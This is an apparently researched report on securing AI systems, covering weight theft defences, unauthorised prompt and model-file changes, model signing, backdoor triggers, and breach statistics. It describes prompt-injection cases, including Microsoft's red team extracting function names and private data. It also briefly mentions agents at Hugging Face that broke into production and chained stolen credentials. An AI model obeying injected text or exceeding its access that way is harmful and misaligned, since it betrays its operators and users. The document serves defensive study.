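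Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how the company was adapting the design for its own servers. Only a small program, the loader, can read the decrypted weights. It runs on a separate virtual machine and accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and the company's build system has signed. The rest of the server, which changes more often, runs outside that virtual machine. An intruder who took it over could send requests to the model but should not be able to read its weights. Anthropic called this early research and made no promises about products.

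Some companies now offer similar protection, mainly to keep customers' data private. Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service designed to hide prompts and answers even from the company that operates the servers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which a model's owner encrypts and signs the weights before distributing them, and only an attested enclave can decrypt them. The owner could then let a customer run the model without handing over a readable copy. *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference*, a forecast on LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

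### Where to keep the key service

The model's owner also has to decide who runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's account at the cloud company that runs the model | Easiest to set up, and may already support attestation | Anyone who takes over the account, or the cloud company itself, can change the policy |
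| The owner's own machine elsewhere | An intruder in the cloud account cannot edit the policy | The owner has to build the service securely and protect its connection to the enclave |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, and a restart may destroy the key |

The first option is the most exposed to ordinary security failures, such as a stolen administrator's login. Even if the policy allows only the right enclave, an intruder who can edit the policy can decrypt the weights. The third option removes that weakness, and RAND's two highest security levels in effect require it.

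For especially dangerous models, the owner can also keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A stolen credential is then useless most of the time, but if a server crashes at night, a person or an automated system has to bring the key service back online before the model can run again.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors. They placed a cheap device between the processor and its memory modules to observe or alter the encrypted data in transit. In some attacks they recovered keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could run any software, forge an attestation that it was an approved enclave, and get the key to the weights from the key service.

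Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI from the most capable states, also notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Buying a newer AI processor does not necessarily help, because memory isolation and code checking on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on an enclave in the server's main processor. A flaw there can expose the AI processor too.

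The makers' position is reasonable for customers worried about remote intruders, like those in nearly all the cases so far. It is less reassuring for a model owner who rents servers in someone else's building and wants protection from the staff there. Anthropic said it would rely on its computing suppliers for physical security while it worked on this weakness. In October 2026, with its own data centres under construction, Anthropic added physical security to its public goals.

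Thiergart and colleagues want AI processors to store their own keys in a part of the chip that the rest of the server cannot read. They also want the processors to encrypt data sent to other processors and to resist tampering wherever data is readable. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so AI companies would have to request them long before the features are needed.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

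The size of the weights is useful here. If a company limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold them, a thief who gets past every other defence still needs time to copy them out. Copying *S* bytes at *r* bits a second takes 8*S*/*r* seconds. For one terabyte:

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
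| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

At 10 gigabits a second, the theft could finish before anyone reads the alert, while at one megabit a second the company has about three months to notice. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it.

A thief can shorten the wait by reducing each number in the weights from 16 bits to four, which often makes a model only slightly worse and would cut 93 days to 23. If the company keeps the same weights in ten places, each with its own one-megabit limit, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth from each and finish in just over two days. The company therefore has to consider the total of its limits as well as each one.

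Any limit on outgoing data must leave room for the model's answers. At about four bytes per token (here a fragment of text), one megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A service that sends out ten million tokens a second would need 320 megabits a second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in about seven hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. They suggest reducing the output, for instance by removing the model's hidden reasoning before an answer leaves.

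A strict limit would also disrupt training across several sites, because the machines constantly exchange large amounts of data. The draft standard requires companies to make larger transfers on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the company's first limits on outgoing data "preliminary". Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies they were not yet low enough. Introducing them had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

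### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the usual reference for how well a company protects its weights. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it, says it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them. The report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attackers a company could probably stop:

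| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
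| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets detailed requirements for the top level. It calls for a network with no outside connections, containing separate areas that hold the weights and run only approved software. The group behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. People from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that does not commit either company to the standard.

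### What the laboratories say they do

Anthropic's 2025 standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes, but not states that specifically target the company. An employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic first argued for this arrangement in 2023, in *Frontier Model Security*, which described a system where nobody has permanent access.

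The company's August 2026 risk report listed ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is. Besides limits on outgoing data and two-person approval, they include a list of programs allowed to run, hardware security keys, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, and a rule rejecting sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Most of these would also suit a bank. The main exception is the limits on outgoing data, which rely on the weights being very large. The public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work.

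Anthropic said that neither it nor any other leading AI developer could currently stop nation-state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws. It is better placed to judge its own security than that of its competitors.

OpenAI published a shorter list in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The company says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and restricts outgoing connections by default where models run. The framework does not specify a speed limit or which RAND level these measures reach. Neither company's list mentions confidential computing for weights, although OpenAI describes its own as incomplete.

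Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version of the policy, says that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, but has not lowered its existing protections.

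Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a stronger argument against pausing than against improving security, because a company that protects its weights better makes its own model harder to steal, whatever its competitors do. Still, the benefit to everyone else is smaller if a thief can steal an equally capable model from a competitor.

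Anthropic has also built a prototype research environment with no outside connections. By October 2026 it had mainly tested how much such an environment would slow its staff, and it has not published a figure for the slowdown. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

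### Insiders, compromised servers and imitation

A key service can verify which software is requesting a key, but not whether the people who approved that software had good intentions. Two-person approval helps because a dishonest employee has to persuade or deceive a colleague. At LiteLLM, one attacker bypassed such a rule with two stolen tokens. Physical security keys make this kind of attack harder, but a colleague may still approve a request out of habit.

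Anthropic's 2025 standard covered only "basic" insiders, whom it defined as people without access to systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had such access or could request it for a limited time. Requiring a second person's approval might still stop a sophisticated insider, but Anthropic did not claim that it would. Thiergart and colleagues would add background checks and close monitoring for the most trusted staff, but they doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

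An intruder who takes over an ordinary model server does not need the key, because the server has already decrypted the weights. An enclave prevents this only if its own program has no exploitable flaw. An intruder may also be able to extract data by chaining approved operations that are harmless individually, and Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI processors have no mechanism to prevent this. The main remaining defences are monitoring and the limit on outgoing data.

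Encryption and limits on outgoing data do little to stop distillation, in which someone trains a model to imitate another model using that model's answers. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the imitator noticeably better at high-risk tasks. If each transcript has 5,000 tokens, 10,000 of them come to about 200 megabytes, which even a connection limited to one megabit a second could carry in about 27 minutes. The answers would also look like ordinary use.

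Anthropic instead makes the answers less useful for training. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text produced between uses of software tools. Models that the company trained on the altered transcripts improved less at programming and hacking than they would have otherwise, while results in biology were mixed. It described these defences as "not yet highly robust". It also expects closing off imitation and other routes to make stealing the weights more attractive.

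A thief might also steal the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to such knowledge and identifies 44 ways to attack it. The knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, so a developer can't protect it by encrypting a single file and withholding the key. Some of it can leak in a short conversation.

### The cost in speed, debugging and lost keys

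Encryption at rest slows a running model very little, because the server decrypts the weights when it loads them. An enclave adds work to each request. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured less than 1% extra delay for a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. That is encouraging, but the result came from an unaudited research prototype and does not show the delay for a much larger model running across many processors that must encrypt everything they send one another.

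An enclave probably hinders debugging more than it reduces speed. Engineers normally diagnose a fault by pausing a program, inspecting its memory or recording its performance in detail. An enclave blocks all of these because an intruder could use them to read the weights. Engineers can reproduce some faults in a separate test system with less valuable weights, but faults that appear only in the real model will take longer to fix. Every change to the enclave program also needs a new measurement in the key service's policy.

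Losing the key could be the most expensive failure. If the only key is in an enclave's memory, a power failure may destroy it and leave the encrypted weights unreadable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying unencrypted copies once the encrypted version is ready, because the unencrypted copies are easier to steal. But a company that does this and then loses its only key would have to train the model again.

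A backup key prevents this, but it is also another key to steal. The company can split it into five shares so that any three can rebuild it and two reveal nothing. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing their share, the chance of losing at least three is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single holder. A thief would also need to steal three shares rather than a single key. This arrangement would not meet RAND's requirement at SL4 and SL5 that the key stay inside an enclave. A company aiming for those levels could keep a second copy of the key in an enclave at another site, with its own power supply, and regularly check that the copy can still decrypt the weights.

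## Unauthorised changes to prompts, tools and model files

An intruder can do serious harm without copying a model's weights. Changing the model, its system prompt or the tools around it can affect every user, and the owner may be slow to notice because nothing is missing.

### A repository token at Amazon

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that programmers add to their code editor. In July 2025 an outsider got malicious code into version 1.84.0, which Amazon then published. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub token in the settings of CodeBuild, Amazon's service for building software automatically. The token was "inappropriately scoped", meaning that it could change source code, which a build job normally only needs to read. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and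 the next release automatically included it.

The added commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025). A syntax error in the malicious code, rather than any Amazon safeguard, prevented them from running. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* reports that the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose Amazon's "AI security theater", so they may have cared more about publicity than damage.

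AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. It also published the bad version's hash so companies could search their machines for copies. In its bulletin, AWS doesn't mention adding a review of repository changes before release. Such a review could catch malicious code even if another token leaked.

### An unreviewed prompt at xAI

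In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement, most of which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes.

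Something similar had happened three months earlier, in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

At Amazon, an outsider had a credential with too many permissions. The fix is to limit what such credentials can do and revoke any that leak. At xAI, the change apparently came from someone with legitimate access, so revoking leaked keys would not have helped, and neither would multi-factor authentication, which an employee can pass. The company needed a system that prevented any one person from changing the prompt alone.

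xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders criticise the official prompt, but it doesn't prove that Grok is running that prompt. Someone who can change the live copy directly could leave the public one untouched.

A company can guard against unauthorised prompt changes by having its servers load prompts only from a repository where every change needs a second person's approval. No employee's account should be able to edit the running copy. The server can also record a hash of the loaded prompt with each answer, so that an alarm goes off if the hash doesn't match an approved version. Staff will sometimes need to change a prompt urgently, for instance to stop the chatbot from giving dangerous advice. The company could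 let one person do so, provided that the change alerts colleagues at once and expires unless someone else approves it.

Users noticed the May change because it was so clumsy. A change that affected only questions about one election candidate might have lasted much longer.

Review also doesn't guarantee that an approved prompt is a good one. xAI blamed the same unauthorised change when Grok later cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. That may be right, but Newsday reported that the official prompt xAI then published contained instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Those approved instructions could also have contributed.

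### Leaked tokens that could change models

Attackers can also alter model files if they have write access to the place where users download them. In November 2023 the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens that people had published by accident. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports that 1,681 of the tokens still worked. These gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft.

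Lasso found that 655 users' tokens had write permission, and 77 of them could change an organisation's files. Those organisations included the developers of Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, three well-known families of open models with millions of downloads. A thief could have replaced a model in Meta's account with an altered one. Lasso created an empty model page called "test" in that account to prove this, but did not report changing any existing model. The tokens also allowed changes to 14 datasets that people downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month, so an attacker could have influenced models later trained on them.

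Lasso warned the owners, and many of them revoked their tokens the same day. Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had revoked all the exposed tokens.

Hugging Face also had to fix an older type of token, which belonged to an organisation instead of a person. It had announced that these tokens were obsolete and blocked them in its Python library, the program that most developers use to connect to the site. But the library runs on the user's computer, where the user can edit it. Lasso changed a few lines and downloaded a private Microsoft model with one of the old tokens. The servers no longer accepted these tokens for writing but still accepted them for reading. After Lasso's report, Hugging Face made the servers reject them for reading as well. Leaks on the site continued, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents found 14 working tokens in a public dataset.

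### How to sign a model

If the publisher signs a model's files, users can detect changes that someone makes with a stolen write token. A large model usually comes as many files, including the weights, a tokenizer (which splits text into the fragments the model reads) and a chat template (which arranges the system prompt and the user's messages). The OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, published a standard way to sign them together in June 2025. The format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, works as follows:

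1. The publisher computes a hash of every file: *hᵢ* = SHA-256(*Fᵢ*).
2. It writes a manifest *M*, which lists each file with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key, *S* = Sign(*k*, *M*), and publishes *M* and *S* in a separate file beside the model.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that *S* is a valid signature on *M* and that it came from the expected publisher.
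5. The software computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest. It loads the model only if every hash matches.

Suppose the insurance company downloads an open model to run its claims assistant. An attacker has used a stolen write token to add one sentence to the chat template, telling the model to recommend payment whenever a claim mentions a certain garage. The insurer's software finds the following (the hashes are invented, and real ones have 64 characters):

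| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 8c41…e07a | 8c41…e07a | Yes |
| Weights, part 2 | 15d9…b362 | 15d9…b362 | Yes |
| Tokenizer | f2a6…094c | f2a6…094c | Yes |
| Chat template | 3b70…d81f | a95e…62c4 | No |

The software does not load the model, even though the weights are intact. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match it. They could sign the new manifest with their own key, but the software would detect the wrong signer. Deleting the signature would work if the insurer's software accepts unsigned models, so the software has to treat a missing signature as a failure.

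*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that attackers can exploit a model's templates and settings when only its weights are signed. Signing and checking the whole release prevents this attack, but open model sites rarely do so, partly because developers expect to edit the templates and settings.

A server that hashes a gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes to check a terabyte, though hashing several files at once can shorten this. That delay is acceptable when a company installs a model, but less so when it has to restart a crashed server quickly.

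### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can check the signatures with a free tool. The tool's page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still labelled it "alpha", meaning early software, in October 2025.

Google tested a more automatic method on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the signer's identity. Publishers do no extra work, which should help adoption. But if the site signs whatever an account uploads, a thief who can upload as that account also gets a valid signature. The prototype records each signature in a public log, where the real owner could spot one they did not make. Signing the model before upload,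 with a credential the site never receives, protects better against a stolen upload token.

Even then, the signature often covers a different file from the one people run. Many users download a compressed ("quantized") copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the model's developer usually makes these copies, and Hugging Face (2026) says such intermediaries now influence much of what typical users can run. The developer's signature does not match the compressed file. The intermediary can sign it, but that signature proves only who made the file, not that they compressed the original faithfully.

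An independent user could check a compressed model by compressing the original again and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, but none fully described the software and machine used.

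Those details matter because processors round numbers differently. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, may combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. The tiny differences change some of the stored weights, so two honest people can get files with different hashes. Liu and Tsai took four models whose publisher had disclosed more than most and supplied two missing details, the compiler's rounding setting and the exact format used for each part of the model. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor. Turning off the combined step hardly affected quality in the one model they tested. Publishers could therefore make most such files checkable with few drawbacks, but someone would have to record these details.

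### Why ordinary tests can miss tampering

Without a trusted hash, the insurer might try to detect tampering by testing the model's answers. This works if the attacker has made the model worse in general, but an attacker can instead add a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as the name of the garage.

Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, and the insurer tests the model on 10,000 such prompts chosen at random. The chance that none contains the trigger is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. If the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker knows, even millions of ordinary tests will probably miss it.

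Comparing the weights helps more, but it isn't enough if legitimate copies can differ. Liu and Tsai tried to distinguish harmless rounding differences from tampering by measuring how the weights had changed. Their method missed small random changes to as many as about 0.2% of the weights, or around three million in the 1.5-billion-parameter model they used. It also missed a targeted change to the table that turns each token into numbers. They therefore recommend reproducing the file exactly instead of relying on a statistical test.

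Reproducing the weights exactly doesn't help if the originals were malicious. A signature has the same limit. For example, LiteLLM's own release process signed a malicious version. An attacker can even design weights that misbehave only after compression, so the insurer should test the compressed copy it plans to run.

### When the signature algorithm fails

All these checks work only if nobody can forge the publisher's signature. If an attacker could work out the private key from the public one, they could sign an altered manifest that would pass every check in the insurer's software. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that an AI model had helped find a weakness of this kind in HAWK, a signature algorithm designed to resist future quantum computers.

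HAWK, a candidate in a NIST competition, had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one non-specialist researcher, found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. For HAWK-256, a small version, it cuts the estimated number of steps needed to recover a private key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, recovery would take under five minutes instead of 585 years.

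Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would require doubling the key size. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK could still be secure but would no longer be efficient enough to compete. The team withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), though Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. Human researchers had already come close, and one reached similar results later that week, so the AI model may have brought the discovery forward only slightly.

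Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did not endanger any signed model. But it shows why a company shouldn't build its systems around a single algorithm that it can't replace. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a NIST paper by Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes how slow past replacements have been. In 2005, researchers found that SHA-1, a hash function then common in digital signatures, was weaker than its designers had intended. NIST now wants everyone to stop using it by the end of 2030, 25 years after that finding. Some systems could not switch sooner because they had to communicate with others that supported only SHA-1.

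Model signing should be easier to update. If a signature algorithm fails, the publisher can sign the same manifest with a new algorithm, without reprocessing a terabyte of weights. The new signature may be larger. Barker and colleagues list a signature from ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard, at 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for an older RSA signature of similar strength. The difference can slow down a busy network connection but is tiny compared with the size of a model. If the hash function fails, the publisher also has to hash every file again.

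The insurer then has to update its software to accept the new algorithm and reject the old one. If the software still accepts the old, broken algorithm, an attacker can use it to forge a signature, and the software will load the altered model.

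## How ordinary faults compare with attacks on the model

Most intruders in the cases so far used a stolen credential, an open server or a flaw in ordinary software. We can't tell from these cases how common such attacks are compared with attacks on the model, because each is a single incident that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Several larger samples exist, but each has its own bias.

### The cheapest path

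*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that academics were studying attacks that criminals rarely used. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would change a model's answer the most. Attackers can use gradients to craft adversarial examples, but this takes a lot of computing power and usually a full copy of the model. An attacker who can reach the same goal more easily will do so.

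The group searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose AI system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small share of the rest, the criminals had used old tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

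Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting attempts, which ignores the attacker's working time. Of 88 papers on attacking AI from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money.

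The group admitted that they could not prove the claim in their title. Their argument is also partly out of date, because it predates the spread of AI agents. Prompt injection doesn't need gradients either. An attacker may only have to write a persuasive sentence in an email, so attacking the model may be easier than finding a leaked key.

### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

Microsoft's red team attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses before outsiders do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations up to October 2024. It reports that simple attacks often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and that the most effective attacks combined weaknesses in several parts of a system.

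One application had a security flaw that no change to its AI model would have fixed. It processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free video library, which let an uploaded file make the server send requests to other addresses, including internal ones that outsiders could not reach. The team uploaded a crafted file, and the application's reply revealed details of internal systems. The developers installed a newer version of FFmpeg and moved it to an environment with no network access, so that another flaw of the same kind would do less harm.

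Another operation depended on the model. The team used prompt injection to learn the names of the application's internal functions, and then to make the model write a program that called them. Running that program let the team take private user data. A model that resisted the injections would have stopped this attack, but an environment that gave the program no access to the data might have stopped it too.

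Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail, and only the one involving FFmpeg was a conventional software flaw. The other four concerned what the models produced, such as dangerous instructions or poor replies to a user in distress. The researchers don't report how many of the 80 operations succeeded by each route. Those counts might not reflect real attacks anyway, because a red team chooses targets based on what the company wants tested, which can differ from what criminals attempt.

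### What developers of AI projects report

Nguyen and two colleagues looked at the problems that developers themselves describe. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from linked projects on GitHub. They labelled 723 posts by hand, trained a small language model to recognise discussions of security, and used it to find 312,868 of them. They then drew a random sample, discarded the model's mistakes, and read the remaining 753 posts closely. Each post could contain several problems and solutions, which they grouped into four themes:

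| Theme | Examples | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | Unsafe file formats, exposed servers, crashes | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | Outdated packages, tokens with too many permissions | 339 | 289 |
| Model | Prompt injection, malicious code in answers | 164 | 33 |
| Data | Leaked or tampered data | 77 | 6 |

The first two themes account for 84% of the problems, but 325 of the 945 system and software problems were incompatibilities, such as a program that crashed because it couldn't read a file. Many security specialists would call these ordinary bugs. Without them, the first two themes still account for 80%.

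These are mentions of problems, few of which describe a break-in. Open-source developers are also likely to discuss problems they can fix. They can replace an outdated package in an afternoon, but most can't retrain somebody else's model. The study leaves out companies that build on closed models. Their developers may worry more about prompt injection and would report it elsewhere.

The solutions column may be more useful. Developers mentioned 33 solutions for 164 model problems, and many of the solutions were workarounds such as rewording a prompt. Ordinary faults already have repairs, which helps explain why ordinary security practice often achieves more for the same effort. The shortage of solutions for model problems is also a reason to do more research on defending models.

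### Breach statistics from 2025 and 2026

Breach reports cover actual break-ins, but most don't separate AI systems from other systems. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the data, including investigators, police forces and insurers. The breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they mostly predate the AI incidents of 2026.

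Verizon found that, in breaches that didn't involve staff errors or misuse, attackers first got in through a software flaw 31% of the time and through credentials 13% of the time. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that flaws were the most common way in. Organisations patched more in 2025 but still fell behind attackers, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026).

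Mandiant's figures for its own investigations in 2025 are similar. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 32% of intrusions began with a software flaw and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures". Faster patching would not have prevented all of that 32%, because attackers began using flaws, by Mandiant's estimate, an average of seven days before a patch came out.

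Figures for stolen credentials depend heavily on what investigators count. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's figure for intrusions that began with stolen credentials. Passwork, which sells a password manager, cites a broader figure from Verizon's data, and Palo Alto Networks gives the broadest, from its investigation team, Unit 42.

| Source | Cases | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityWeek | Mandiant's investigations | Stolen credentials as the way in | 9% |
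| Verizon | 19,905 breaches | Credential abuse as the way in | 13% |
| Passwork | Verizon's breaches | Credential abuse at any point | 39% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Unit 42's investigations | Any identity weakness that played a material role | Almost 90% |

The agents at Hugging Face entered production through a flaw in a program and then used one credential after another. A count of entry points would record that intrusion under software flaws, even though it relied mostly on credentials.

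IBM's annual study includes questions about AI. It covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird reports that 21% had an incident involving their AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the causes frequently include compromised APIs, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services, which are problems that IBM sells products to address.

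IBM also found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. But only 40% of all organisations in the study used access controls on their AI models and data, so many of the breached organisations would be expected to lack them anyway. If both figures describe the same 602 organisations and the same controls, about 32% of those without controls (116 of 361) had an AI-related breach, compared with about 4% of those with them (10 of 241).

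The controls may not explain all of the eightfold difference. Organisations that restrict access to their AI are probably more careful in other ways too. An organisation that has just had a breach may also be quicker to admit that its controls were inadequate.

### What the counts miss

A stolen API key leaves evidence that is fairly easy to recognise, such as a large bill or requests from an unknown address, but a manipulated answer can look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. If a hidden sentence in a letter leads an insurer's AI assistant to recommend an undeserved payment, an employee may approve it without anyone learning why the model recommended it.

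Differences in how often victims detect and report incidents could badly distort the record. Suppose a database contains 90 ordinary breaches and 10 attacks on models. If victims detect and report half of the ordinary breaches but only one in 20 attacks on models, there were actually 180 ordinary breaches and 200 attacks on models. Nobody knows the real rates, so the 9:1 ratio in the database would be poor evidence that ordinary breaches were more common.

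A database can also be biased in the other direction. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 500 attacks in which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the way the system was deployed. The analysis used MITRE ATLAS, which is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI and so will naturally be weighted towards attacks on models rather than leaked passwords.

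Krawczyk and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which listed 1,366 incidents in March 2026, rarely records technical causes consistently. Apruzzese and colleagues had searched this database for gradient attacks and found none, but the inconsistent records make that result weaker evidence than it seems.

Counting incidents also gives small and large losses equal weight. Thousands of leaked keys that their owners revoke within an hour may do less harm than one theft of a frontier model's weights. IBM's cost figures give some indication of severity. Prompt injection incidents cost an average of $5.89 million, 18% more than the $4.99 million average for all breaches. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, reports a similar gap between incidents that involved AI ($5.33 million) and those that did not ($4.70 million). But average costs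 don't show how often prompt injection happens, and they leave out attacks that companies haven't noticed.

### The case for defending the model

Prompt injection works even against a company that has installed every patch and never leaked a password, because its AI agent already has valid credentials and the attacker only has to influence how the agent uses them.

Attacks on the model also have no complete fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output and reveal any private information it has been given. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will make the model produce it. Training and filters can make such prompts harder to find.

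A revoked key fails however many times an attacker tries it, but an imperfect defence is more likely to be beaten the more often the attacker tries. If a filter stops 99% of injected emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through.

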